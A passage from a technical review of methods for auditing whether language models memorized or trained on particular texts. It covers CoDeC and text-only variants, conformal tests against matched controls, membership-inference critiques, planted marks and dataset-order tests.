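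The researchers used OLMo's training data to check whether exposure explained this. They compared questions whose source text occurs in that data with those whose source text does not, using four open models, four sets of questions and five kinds of damage. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a difference at the 95% level, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The researchers then wrote new questions that no model could have seen. All eight models lost less on those written in MNLI's style than on those without its telltale words, such as a negation that gives away a contradiction. In this case, robustness depended on how the questions were written. The comparison by exposure is limited, though, because the training data often contained the source sentences but rarely the complete questions.

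An auditor should therefore not treat a sharp drop as proof of memorization, or a small one as proof of its absence. PEARL is most useful for choosing which passages to examine with a stronger test. It needs about 60 calls per text. The auditor should also run the same alterations on unseen texts that the model completes equally well when they are unaltered.

### Adding related text

An auditor can also leave the passage intact and put related text in front of it, which avoids having to decide how much damage makes a fair test. If a model wasn't trained on a collection of patents, putting one patent in the prompt should help it predict the next, because it can pick up the vocabulary and layout. The example helps little if the model was trained on the collection. The extra text may also disturb the model's recall of the exact words, the effect SimMIA relies on.

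Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, turned this into a test called CoDeC. It needs gray-box access. For every text in a dataset, the auditor does the following:

1. Compute the average log-probability of the text's tokens.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front and compute the average again, for the original text only.
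3. Record whether the average went down.

The score is the share of texts for which adding a second text lowers the average. If the average falls for 870 of 1,000 texts, the dataset scores 87%. A hundred texts are enough for a stable result.

In the researchers' own tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for a test based on average token probabilities. When the researchers trained four models further on chosen datasets, the CoDeC scores for those datasets rose above 90%.

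Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating a score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, in some cases because their texts were so varied that seeing one did not help the model predict another. The researchers therefore advise comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for one that stands out.

A high CoDeC score does not prove that the dataset was in the training data. After the researchers trained Pythia on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions the model had not seen. CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text, which is useful to someone who wants to know whether a benchmark score is inflated. It is less useful to a publisher who needs to show that a developer used its articles and not similar ones.

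### Counting changed predictions

Most chatbots do not return the probabilities CoDeC needs. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) describes a version of CoDeC that needs only text, as long as the auditor can make the model continue a passage. At each tested position, the auditor gives the model the true text up to that point and asks for the next token, then asks again with related passages in front. Both times, the auditor records only whether the model produced the true token.

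If the related passages turn a wrong prediction into a right one, they have helped at that position. If they turn a right prediction into a wrong one, they have hurt. Positions where nothing changes are ignored:

score = positions hurt ÷ (positions hurt + positions helped)

In one example, the researchers tested Pythia 410M on two patents. For the patent in its training data, the added text helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. For a 2025 patent, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, for a score of 1/11, or 0.09.

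The choice of added text matters. Lau and colleagues add 100 tokens from each of the three other texts in the dataset that share the most words with the suspect text. On two small models, this gave an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for randomly chosen texts. Adding 16 texts instead of one made almost no difference.

The score depends partly on how predictable the text is. Added text can hurt only where the model was right without it and help only where the model was wrong, so when the model already predicts a text well, added text has more chances to hurt and fewer to help. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers scored texts by the model's accuracy without added text, using the same number of calls. This gave an AUC of 0.79 for whole datasets, well below the full test's 0.95, so the added text provides information that accuracy does not.

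### Why random positions waste queries

Added text changes the model's prediction at only about 10% of positions. The auditor calls the model twice at every position tested, but at the other 90% doesn't learn whether the added text helps or hurts.

Call the share of positions that change ρ. If an auditor tests W positions chosen at random, about ρW of them will change, and only those count toward the score. The standard error of a score s based on n changed positions is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 0.5, the auditor needs 50 changed positions to bring the standard error down to 0.07. With ρ = 0.1, that takes about 500 random positions, or 1,000 calls. An auditor who could test only the positions that change would need 50 positions and 100 calls. In general:

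random positions needed = targeted positions needed ÷ ρ

Lau and colleagues derive this ratio from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to differ greatly from its true value. They also simulated the ideal case by testing every position and keeping only those that changed. To reach an AUC of 0.75, random selection needed at least 8.8 times as many positions.

In a real audit nobody knows in advance which positions will change, so the researchers predict them from phrases found in both the suspect text and the added text. If both contain "electromagnetic interference shielding layer", the word "layer" ends a shared run of four words, and the added text gives the model strong evidence for it. The program ranks positions by the length of the shared run that ends there, ignoring the first ten tokens of the text and any run of a single token, and tests the top 16. The researchers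 call this the longest common subsequence (LCS), although the procedure they describe counts only unbroken runs.

The shortcut needs about a third as many queries as random selection for the same accuracy. It favors positions where the added text helps, because a model that has not seen the passage can copy the shared phrase. Finding positions that change is not the main reason it needs fewer queries. In one experiment, 14% of the positions it chose in seen passages changed, compared with 12% of random positions. In unseen passages, the figures were 25% and 15%.

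In the same experiment, the added text hurt at 20% of the changed positions in seen text and 7% in unseen text. With random positions, it hurt at 36% and 21%. The added passages usually helped more than they hurt, even for text the models had trained on, so the evidence of training is the difference between seen and unseen text. A score of 0.2 can indicate that a model trained on a text when positions are chosen the first way, and that it did not when they are chosen at random. An auditor therefore has to run the control texts with exactly the same settings.

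With 16 positions per text, a dataset of 100 texts takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 calls. The original SimMIA needs nearly twice as many for a single 32-word text.

### How the tests compare

Lau and colleagues compared their test with others on 11 open models, using datasets the models had trained on and others that were mostly newer. The continuation test gave each model a true 50-token prefix and measured how far its output matched the original before the first error. The last column shows how well each test did when applied to one text at a time.

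| Test | Access | AUC for datasets | Training datasets flagged at a 5% false-positive rate | AUC for single texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Text only | 0.952 | 89% | 0.780 |
| Continuation | Text only | 0.732 | 35% | 0.542 |
| SimMIA | Text only | 0.674 | 6% | 0.558 |
| SaMIA | Text only | 0.562 | 32% | 0.547 |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | 0.961 | 70% | 0.856 |
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | 0.585 | 12% | 0.589 |

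The new test performs nearly as well as CoDeC without access to any probabilities. SaMIA and SimMIA do much worse here than in the studies that introduced them. SimMIA's results also vary widely between models, from 0.88 on Pythia 1.4B to 0.35 on OLMo 7B, which is worse than guessing.

When applied to single texts, the new test flagged only 17% of those in the training data at a 5% false-positive rate, so it is little use to the author of one short article. Zawalski and colleagues suggest dividing a book into pieces and treating them as a dataset, which would also give the new test enough material. The auditor would then need control books of the same kind, divided in the same way.

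When the researchers set each model's threshold using the other models' results, the test wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen datasets. Six of the nine errors involved the same collection of 2025 patents. Patents follow a fixed style, and the models had trained on many older ones. The error rate for one kind of text can be much higher than the overall rate.

Most of the unseen datasets in this comparison were newer than the training data, and a classifier given only the texts could partly tell the two apart, with an AUC of 0.72. Lau and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the age of the texts could not matter. They used a set of arithmetic word problems and a set of Python problems, which a text classifier can separate perfectly. They trained Pythia 410M on neither set, one of them, or both.

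| Pythia 410M trained further on | Score, arithmetic problems | Score, Python problems | AUC between the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Arithmetic only | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Python only | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The score depended on what the model had trained on, not on the difference between the texts. This is the best evidence that the test measures exposure, though the model had just trained on the problems four times.

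A larger experiment used 56 versions of 14 models, each trained once on a random selection from 16 newer datasets. The new test's AUC for datasets was 0.86, compared with 0.95 for CoDeC. SaMIA reached 0.84, far above its 0.56 on ordinary training data, so it can detect recent and concentrated training that it would miss in a large corpus. Measuring the model's accuracy without added text beat the new test, scoring 0.92 to 0.94 with the same number of calls. Adding text is worthwhile mainly when each dataset was a small part of the training data, which is the usual situation for a commercial model.

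### Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi

Lau and colleagues then ran the test on five commercial models through their public interfaces. They used 12 datasets, including older collections that the models had probably trained on and two controls from 2026. The tests cost at most $133 in total. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most expensive, at about $6 per dataset, and DeepSeek-V3 cost about 26 cents.

The test depends on the model continuing a passage instead of replying to it. The researchers checked this on open models fine-tuned as assistants. When they sent the passage as a user's message, the model's first choice was the true next token at only 1.6% of positions. When they used prefill to place the passage at the start of the model's reply, the figure was 72.6%, almost the same as without any chat format. They therefore used only interfaces that offered prefill, which some providers have withdrawn for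 newer models.

Prefill did not work on the two Claude models. Without added text, about 93% of the replies answered as an assistant instead of continuing the document. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the true token at 0.5% of positions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.2%. The scores mostly measured which prompt made the model stop continuing the text. Opus's perfect score of 1.00 on a set of mathematics problems came from three changed predictions in a single document. The researchers do not treat any of the Claude scores as evidence of contamination.

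The other three models did continue the passages, but the scores did not separate likely training data from the controls.

| Dataset | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, from the Pile | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Court opinions, from the Pile | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Reddit posts from 2026 (control) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Mathematics competition, 2026 (control) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

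On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Wikipedia and the court opinions scored above both controls, as expected, but the margins of error overlapped. MMLU scored below the controls on all three models, even though it has been on the web since 2020.

The test is designed for a model that always outputs the most likely token, but Kimi's provider required a temperature of 0.6, which makes the choice of tokens partly random. This probably explains little of the failure, because raising the temperature from 0 to 1 on six open models lowered the AUC for single texts only from 0.81 to 0.77.

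Lau and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability. A strong model already predicts common text so well that added passages change few of its predictions, so the score depends on only a few positions. The control scores may reflect a related problem. On unseen datasets, Pythia 410M scored about 0.09, because added text nearly always helped it. On Reddit posts from 2026, the three commercial models scored between 0.46 and 0.48. They probably need less help with unfamiliar writing than a small model does, so the test's contrast between seen and unseen text shrinks from both sides.

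The controls also have weaknesses. The 2026 mathematics set had only 25 usable problems. The developers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have not said when their training data ends, so those models may have trained on some of the control texts. That would raise the control scores and hide a real difference.

An auditor can detect the Claude problem for a few cents, before paying for a full run, by giving the model the openings of some ordinary documents and counting how often it produces the true next token. If the rate is about 1% rather than about 70%, the model is not continuing the text and the score will be meaningless. The DeepSeek problem shows up only after the auditor tests the model on datasets it almost certainly trained on, so an audit should include some of these as well as the unseen controls.

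## Telling memorization from predictable text

A model can give a passage a high probability because it memorized the passage or because the passage is easy to guess, and the probability alone does not show which. Every outside test therefore needs control texts that the model cannot have memorized. The model's scores on these texts show how well it predicts text without memorization.

In a 2026 paper on calibrated thresholds, Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd test. They gave the assistant version of OLMo 2 32B the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and asked it to repeat them. It repeated 70.1% exactly. It did about as well on 3,000 entries written after its training ended, repeating 70.6%, because it only had to copy the prompt.

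One test that researchers use can count a sentence as memorized even if the model never saw it in training. The test searches for an odd string of tokens that makes the model produce the sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Using Llama 2 13B and a slightly relaxed success rule, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Llama may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but passing this test is not evidence that it did.

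### Ranking a text among controls

The auditor needs a rule for how far a suspect text must outscore the controls. Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, which relies only on ranks and assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. The auditor scores N controls and the suspect text in exactly the same way and computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the suspect text) ÷ (N + 1)

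If p is no higher than the false-positive rate chosen in advance, the auditor calls the text memorized.

With 99 controls and a 5% false-positive rate, p can be at most 5/100, so no more than four controls may score as high as the suspect text. In other words, the text must beat the fifth-highest control. Suppose the five highest controls have these probabilities:

| Rank among controls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
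|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

A suspect text with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶ has four controls above it, so p = 0.05 and it passes. A text at 4 × 10⁻⁶ ties with the fifth control, so p = 0.06 and it fails.

If the suspect text was not in the training data and the auditor picked it the same way as the 99 controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It beats the fifth-highest control only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false positive is 5/100. Ties count against the suspect text, so they can only make false positives rarer. This reasoning requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the suspect text with a control would not change the probabilities of the scores.

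The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, the p-value cannot fall below 1/100, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. An unlucky set may contain mostly hard-to-predict texts, which makes the threshold too low. With 99 independently drawn controls, the true false-positive rate is between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of possible sets. With 999, it is between 3.7% and 6.4%.

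The guarantee covers one text at a time. An auditor who tests 200 passages from an unseen book at 5% should expect about ten false positives. Dividing the 5% by 200 would keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, but would require at least 3,999 controls. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged passages. The auditor sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most r × 0.05 ÷ 200, and flags the first r passages. With only 99 controls, this flags nothing unless at least 40 passages beat every control or many more come close. The procedure's guarantee assumes that the unseen passages are independent, which overlapping passages from one book are not.

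### Ten tokens and fifty tokens

Cooper and colleagues tried the test on OLMo 2 32B. They compared the 5,000 Wikipedia training passages mentioned in the first section with 5,000 controls. The training passages came from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, and the controls came from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text by greedy decoding.

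| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the first row | 24% | 5% |

The test flags 7.54% of the training passages. An auditor who looked only at those passages would count them all as memorized, but the test also flags unseen text about a quarter as often. For 50-token suffixes, the rate for unseen text is 0.04%, based on a single control that the model reproduced. That control contained older text, so the rate is too high.

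Greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces a suffix, but an auditor who can see probabilities can set a threshold for any false-positive rate that the number of controls allows. At a rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix counts as memorized only if its probability is above 0.95, because many short continuations are almost certain even in unseen text. For a 50-token suffix, the threshold is only 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. After subtracting the 0.1% expected by chance, the researchers found that 1.06% of training passages passed at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50. The test therefore detects more memorization with long suffixes, even though the model reproduces them far less often.

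An auditor who can see only the model's text output cannot take full advantage of this, because they would need about 340,000 tries for a 95% chance of generating a suffix with a probability of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶.

### Four pairs of books

The conformal test does not apply to a single book, because overlapping passages from one book are not separate draws from a larger population. Cooper and colleagues instead compared each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a book by the same author published after the model's December 2023 training cutoff. For each pair, they scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books and set the threshold at the newer book's highest score, rounded up to the next power of ten.

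| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share of book memorized | Share at a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | One suffix | Not reported |

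These results are for Llama 3.1 70B. The thresholds are small because they apply to a whole 50-token suffix, which has a probability of 10⁻²¹ even if each token has a probability of about 38%. The earlier study of 200 books counted only suffixes with a probability of at least 0.1%, so it missed most of the memorization that this comparison detects.

*Killer Instinct* is almost 20 years older than its control, yet only one of its suffixes passed, so a difference in age does not always produce a high percentage.

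Each threshold depends on a single passage in a single book, which weakens the comparison. Another book by the same author might contain a more predictable passage, and the percentages include no margin of error for this. But raising the thresholds 100,000-fold removed less than a fifth of the memorized text in each of the first three books, so the main finding does not depend on the exact thresholds.

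Much of the memorized text can't practically be extracted. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would reliably come out word for word within 100,000 tries. Allowing five edits per suffix raises this to 18.7%. Other methods can sometimes extract text with less compute than random sampling. A beam search that used about as much compute as 20 samples recovered 10.4% of the book exactly, including 1.8% that sampling would not reliably reach in 100,000 tries.

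Some authors, such as Arthur Conan Doyle, have no new book to use as a control. For the Sherlock Holmes stories, Cooper and colleagues suggest using recent mysteries by other writers or general English prose. The auditor should then report that the control is a looser match.

### Controls that quote older text

A control text written after training can still contain training data. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama has almost certainly memorized. If the auditor leaves those lines in the control, the threshold may rise so high that hardly anything in *The Hunger Games* passes. Cooper and colleagues used an AI model to search the web for the highest-scoring control passages, and had a person check each match before removing it.

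A few such passages can greatly change the measured memorization rate. The researchers found older text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. At the strictest setting, which requires a text to beat every control, the rate was 0.44% with those 12 included and 3.06% without them.

Old quotations in the controls make an audit miss memorized text, but they do not lead to false accusations. Removing controls can, because discarding a high-scoring control can lower the threshold. The auditor should therefore publish a list of the discarded passages and their older sources, and keep any passage whose older source nobody can find.

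### When the controls are newer

Controls can also be harder to predict than the suspect texts, which makes the threshold too low. Newer texts, for example, may discuss events and products that appeared after the model was trained, and they may follow different conventions.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how much this matters in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They built "blind" classifiers that look only at the texts and never query a model, so they cannot detect memorization. On all eight collections studied, these classifiers still separated members from non-members better than the best published membership test did. The table shows five of the eight.

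| Collection | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA, popular older books and books from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Research papers, all earlier months and March 2023 | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, February 2023 and March 2023 | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |
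| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |

SaMIA and SimMIA did well on WikiMIA. Checking only whether the latest date mentioned in a text falls before 2023 identified 52.3% of that set's members. For the first set of research papers, the classifier used the years of the works each paper cited. Even papers one month apart differed. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

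Removing every difference between members and non-members is hard. In *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024) reported an AUC of 0.856 for a test that uses token probabilities to decide whether a model trained on a whole book. They tried to rule out differences in age by using only books first published between 1850 and 1910. The members were books that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, had added before February 2019, and the non-members were later additions. But the library had changed its standard preface in the meantime, and links that once ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Das and colleagues re-created the collection, which was not public, and used such details to tell the two groups apart. Even without the formatting, a classifier that used only the books' text found 16.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

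These results show that a good score on these collections is not evidence of memorization, because a method with no access to the model can score higher. They do not prove that the published tests rely on dates or file names. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges that *WikiMIA-24*, a version of WikiMIA with later dates, probably has the same flaw.

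An auditor can run the same check before querying the model by training a simple classifier on some of the suspect texts and controls, then testing it on the rest. If the classifier can tell the two groups apart, the controls are a poor match. If it can't, but there are only a few dozen texts, that is weak evidence that the controls match. The auditor can also score both groups with an older model that trained on neither. If the suspect texts still score higher, they are easier to predict.

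Cooper and colleagues also split their Wikipedia passages by date, so their certified rates depend on the assumption that entries from 2024 are no harder to predict than slightly older ones. Some error in that assumption would not overturn the 50-token result, since nearly 30 times as many training passages as controls passed the 0.1% threshold, but it could overturn a result with a much smaller gap.

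### Membership tests on matched data

The cleanest controls come from a random split that the developer made before training. Duan, Suri and colleagues used the Pile's split to create the MIMIR benchmark in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They ran five membership tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. All five tests used token probabilities, which a text-only auditor doesn't get. Even so, almost every AUC was below 0.6, except on code from GitHub. The simplest test, based on the average probability of a text's tokens, reached 0.516 on Wikipedia with the largest model.

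*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) reports the same drop for one test, Min-K%, which scores a text by its least probable tokens. The test's AUC was about 0.7 on WikiMIA but about 0.5 on a random split of Wikipedia text from the Pile.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the poor results. First, a language model usually trains on each text about once, among billions of others, and the tests worked better on models that had made several passes over their data. Second, the held-out texts share many phrases with the training data. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia passages also occurred in the Pile's training portion.

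These near-chance results are compatible with the conformal test's success on Wikipedia. AUC measures how well a test does on a typical text, and most texts leave no detectable trace. Suppose a test ranks 2.7% of members above every non-member but cannot tell the rest from non-members. Its AUC is 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.5, or about 0.51, yet the few texts it ranks highest are nearly certain to be members.

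Membership scores also don't reliably show which version of a text was in the training data. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training texts, the tests classified the altered copies as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) describe the opposite error, in which tests flag unseen texts because they closely resemble members. They point out that a company accused in court could use this error to discredit the auditor. It matters more to a plaintiff who has to show which copy the developer used than to a memorization audit, where near-copies count as the same text.

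### The argument that membership inference proves nothing

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better controls cannot fully solve the problem. To accuse a developer of training on a text, an auditor must show that the model would probably have scored the text lower if it had not trained on it. Measuring that directly would mean retraining the model many times without the text, and an outsider has neither the data nor the money to do so.

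Controls measure how the existing model scores other texts, not how a model trained without the suspect text would score that text. Suppose half of all training runs without the suspect text would still produce a model that scores it highly, but none would produce a model that scores any control highly. The false-positive rate estimated from the controls would be zero, while the true rate for this text would be 50%.

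Zhang and colleagues also object to using texts from just after the model's training cutoff as closely matched controls for texts from just before it. This comparison helps only people whose texts date from the last weeks before the cutoff, and the developer may have collected the source of those texts a year earlier. Published cutoff dates are also unreliable, because developers sometimes add newer data.

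Maini and colleagues suggested that authors use their own unpublished drafts as controls. The final version of a text is usually more polished than the drafts, so the model may assign it a higher probability for that reason. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter, but on none of the novels, would still find the published text more probable than the same text with the other name. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the novels.

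These objections still partly apply to the conformal test. Its guarantee holds only if the auditor picked the text in the same way as the controls, whereas a publisher usually brings an article it already suspects was memorized. The developer can reply that this article is unusually predictable. This is plausible when the article scores only slightly above the threshold, but not when the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage whose probability is thousands of times that of any control. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept long verbatim extraction as sound evidence, although they do not define which other outputs a model might plausibly have written.

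Extracting a passage from a novel still does not show that the developer had the whole novel, because the passage may have come from a website that quotes it, as with the study guides mentioned earlier.

### Completing text that was not in the training data

Some researchers doubt that even extraction is evidence of memorization. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) reports that a model can complete a passage word for word without having that exact passage in its training data.

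Cooper and colleagues reply that the 2025 experiments left near-copies of the passages in the training data. The test passages included quotations from the US Constitution, which appears online in many slightly different versions. A model trained on many of those versions has memorized the text, even if none of them matches the test passage exactly. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure is not evidence against another that sets its threshold using matched controls.

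The first reply is convincing if near-copies count as the same text, as they do in most memorization research. But the 2025 finding still matters to anyone who checks a corpus by exact search, because a developer could truthfully report that a passage does not occur in its data even though its model outputs that passage on request.

Cooper and colleagues argue that whether a match could be luck depends on how many tries the model needed to produce it. If a passage comes out in 20 tries and comparable unseen passages would need more than 10²⁰, the match is not luck. Developers sometimes blame luck because a model that samples at random can in principle write any text.

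### Marks planted before publication

Authors who plan ahead can create perfectly matched controls. Before publishing a text, the author draws one string at random from a long list, inserts it in the text and keeps the others secret. Once a model is released, the author uses it to score every string on the list and checks where the published one ranks. Zhang and colleagues recommend this as one of three sound ways to prove that a model was trained on a particular text.

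If the model did not train on the text, the published string is one of M equally likely strings, so the chance that it ranks in the top k is at most k/M. For example, a string that ranks 7th out of 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.7%. The conformal test uses the same argument, but here the random draw guarantees that the controls match, so the author does not have to assume it.

The guarantee holds only if the draw was random and the string did not influence anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where readers will not see or quote it. The author must also be able to prove later which string was drawn and what the alternatives were, for instance by leaving the full list with a third party before publication.

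Ranking the strings requires access to token probabilities. With text-only access, the author can try to make the model write the mark. A model that never trained on a random nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it on each try, so a success within 1,000 tries would be overwhelming evidence that the model trained on it. But this test works only if the model has memorized the number almost perfectly, while ranking can detect much weaker memorization.

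A mark that appears only once will rarely be enough. The near-chance results on the Pile suggest that a single exposure usually has little effect on a model. Suppose that training lifts a published mark, on average, from the 50th to the 55th percentile of its list. The author would need about 200 independent marks to have an 80% chance of detecting this at a 5% false-positive rate. If the average rises only to 51.6, which corresponds to the AUC of 0.516 on Wikipedia, the author would need about 2,000. A newspaper could reach that number by putting a different mark in each article, but a writer with one short story could not. The true numbers may be lower, because a model cannot predict a random string and so has more to learn from it than from ordinary text.

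Repeating one mark many times should strengthen the trace, but developers routinely remove duplicate text. If a developer keeps one copy of each repeated passage, a thousand copies of a mark are reduced to one. Marks that differ from article to article survive that step, but they may still be lost if the developer drops hidden page code or filters out text that looks like gibberish.

A natural-looking trap sentence is more likely to get through such filters. Others have proposed these sentences as "copyright traps", but Zhang and colleagues note that the original proposal did not rank the published trap against unused ones, so it gave no limit on false positives. An author can add that limit by drawing the sentence at random from a list of equally plausible ones. If a filter removes the inserted text, the test can no longer detect training on the document, but its false-positive rate does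 not rise. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer left the document out.

A watermark spreads a similar signal through the whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the author uses a program that favors green ones. If a model trained on enough of this text, its output will contain unusually many green tokens. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 28 green tokens where about 9 would be normal. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They report that the signal is detectable when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. That share may be realistic when a company trains an existing model further on a small dataset, but no single author supplies 5% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

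### Testing the published order of a dataset

Even if a benchmark's owner planted nothing in it, the order of its questions can serve the same purpose. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders. A model that did train on the file may assign each question a slightly higher probability when it follows the same question as in the file. Oren and colleagues (2023) proposed a contamination test based on question order, which gives a simple p-value.

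The auditor joins the questions in their published order, computes the probability of the whole text, and does the same for many random shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

If the published order beats each of 999 shuffles, p is 0.001. The questions are identical in every version, so their age, style and difficulty cannot explain the result, and the auditor needs no control texts. Scoring 1,000 versions of a 100,000-token benchmark means processing 100 million tokens, which would cost about $30 at the prices assumed earlier for Llama 3.1 70B.

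The questions have to be in an arbitrary order, though. If the owner sorted them by date, topic or difficulty, a model might assign that order a higher probability than others without having trained on it. The owner can avoid this by shuffling the questions before publishing the benchmark and recording how they did it.

This test also requires the probabilities the model assigns to supplied text, so it does not work on most chatbots. It detects training only on a file that kept the published order. If the developer shuffled the questions or collected them one by one from different websites, the test will find nothing, even if the model memorized every answer. Removing duplicate files keeps the order in the remaining copy, but the model then trains on that order fewer times, which makes it harder to detect.

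### Metrics that claim to need no labels

Good controls are hard to find, so some researchers have tried to do without labelled members and non-members. In *PerProb*, Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025) compare what a model writes before and after training. They had GPT-2 and GPT-Neo write 1,000 texts for each of three datasets, trained stand-in models on similar data, and had those write another 1,000 texts from the same prompts. They compared the results using two measures of how confidently the models predicted the texts, perplexity and average log-probability. For a single text, these measures give the same information, since perplexity is e raised to minus the average log-probability.

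A change in these measures shows that training affected the model's writing, but not that the model memorized anything. A model trained on film reviews will write more confident film reviews even if it cannot recall any of the originals. The comparison also cannot show whether the model memorized a particular text, which is what most auditors want to know.

PerProb also includes a classification test, which does use labelled members and non-members. Liao and colleagues report an average F1-score of around 70%, where F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are members with the share of members that the test flags. They treat anything above 50% as a successful attack. But if half the texts are members, a test that flags every text has an F1-score of 67%, barely below the reported average.

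Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, address predictability more directly. A model might continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that name is a common placeholder. Their metric therefore asks whether a suffix is much more probable after its own prefix than after other prefixes. It counts a suffix s as memorized after prefix p only if both of these hold:

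- P(s given p) > m
- P(s given p) ÷ P(s) > n

Here m and n are cutoffs that the auditor chooses, and P(s) is the average probability of the suffix after many prefixes drawn at random from the training data. Suppose a suffix has a probability of 0.4 after its own prefix. If its average probability after random prefixes is 0.1, the ratio is only 4, and the suffix is probably just common. If the average is 10⁻⁶, the ratio is 400,000.

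To validate the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues compared it with counterfactual memorization, which requires retraining. They chose 50 passages from a Wikipedia dataset, trained a GPT-2 model on the full data, and then retrained it without each passage in turn. The correlation between the two measures was an encouraging 0.71, but the suffixes were all names and the model had only 124 million parameters. On the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorized under earlier definitions failed the new criterion.

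The metric removes common suffixes, but not all predictable ones. If a prefix counts from 1 to 50, almost any model will continue with 51, 52 and 53. Those numbers are very unlikely after a random prefix, so the ratio is enormous even though the model is only counting. Matched controls would reveal this, because the model would continue other counting sequences just as well.

The average P(s) is also hard to estimate for long suffixes. A suffix may be likely after one prefix in a million and practically impossible after the rest. A sample of 1,000 prefixes will probably miss any prefix that makes the suffix likely. The estimate of P(s) is then too small and the ratio too large, which biases the test toward finding memorization.

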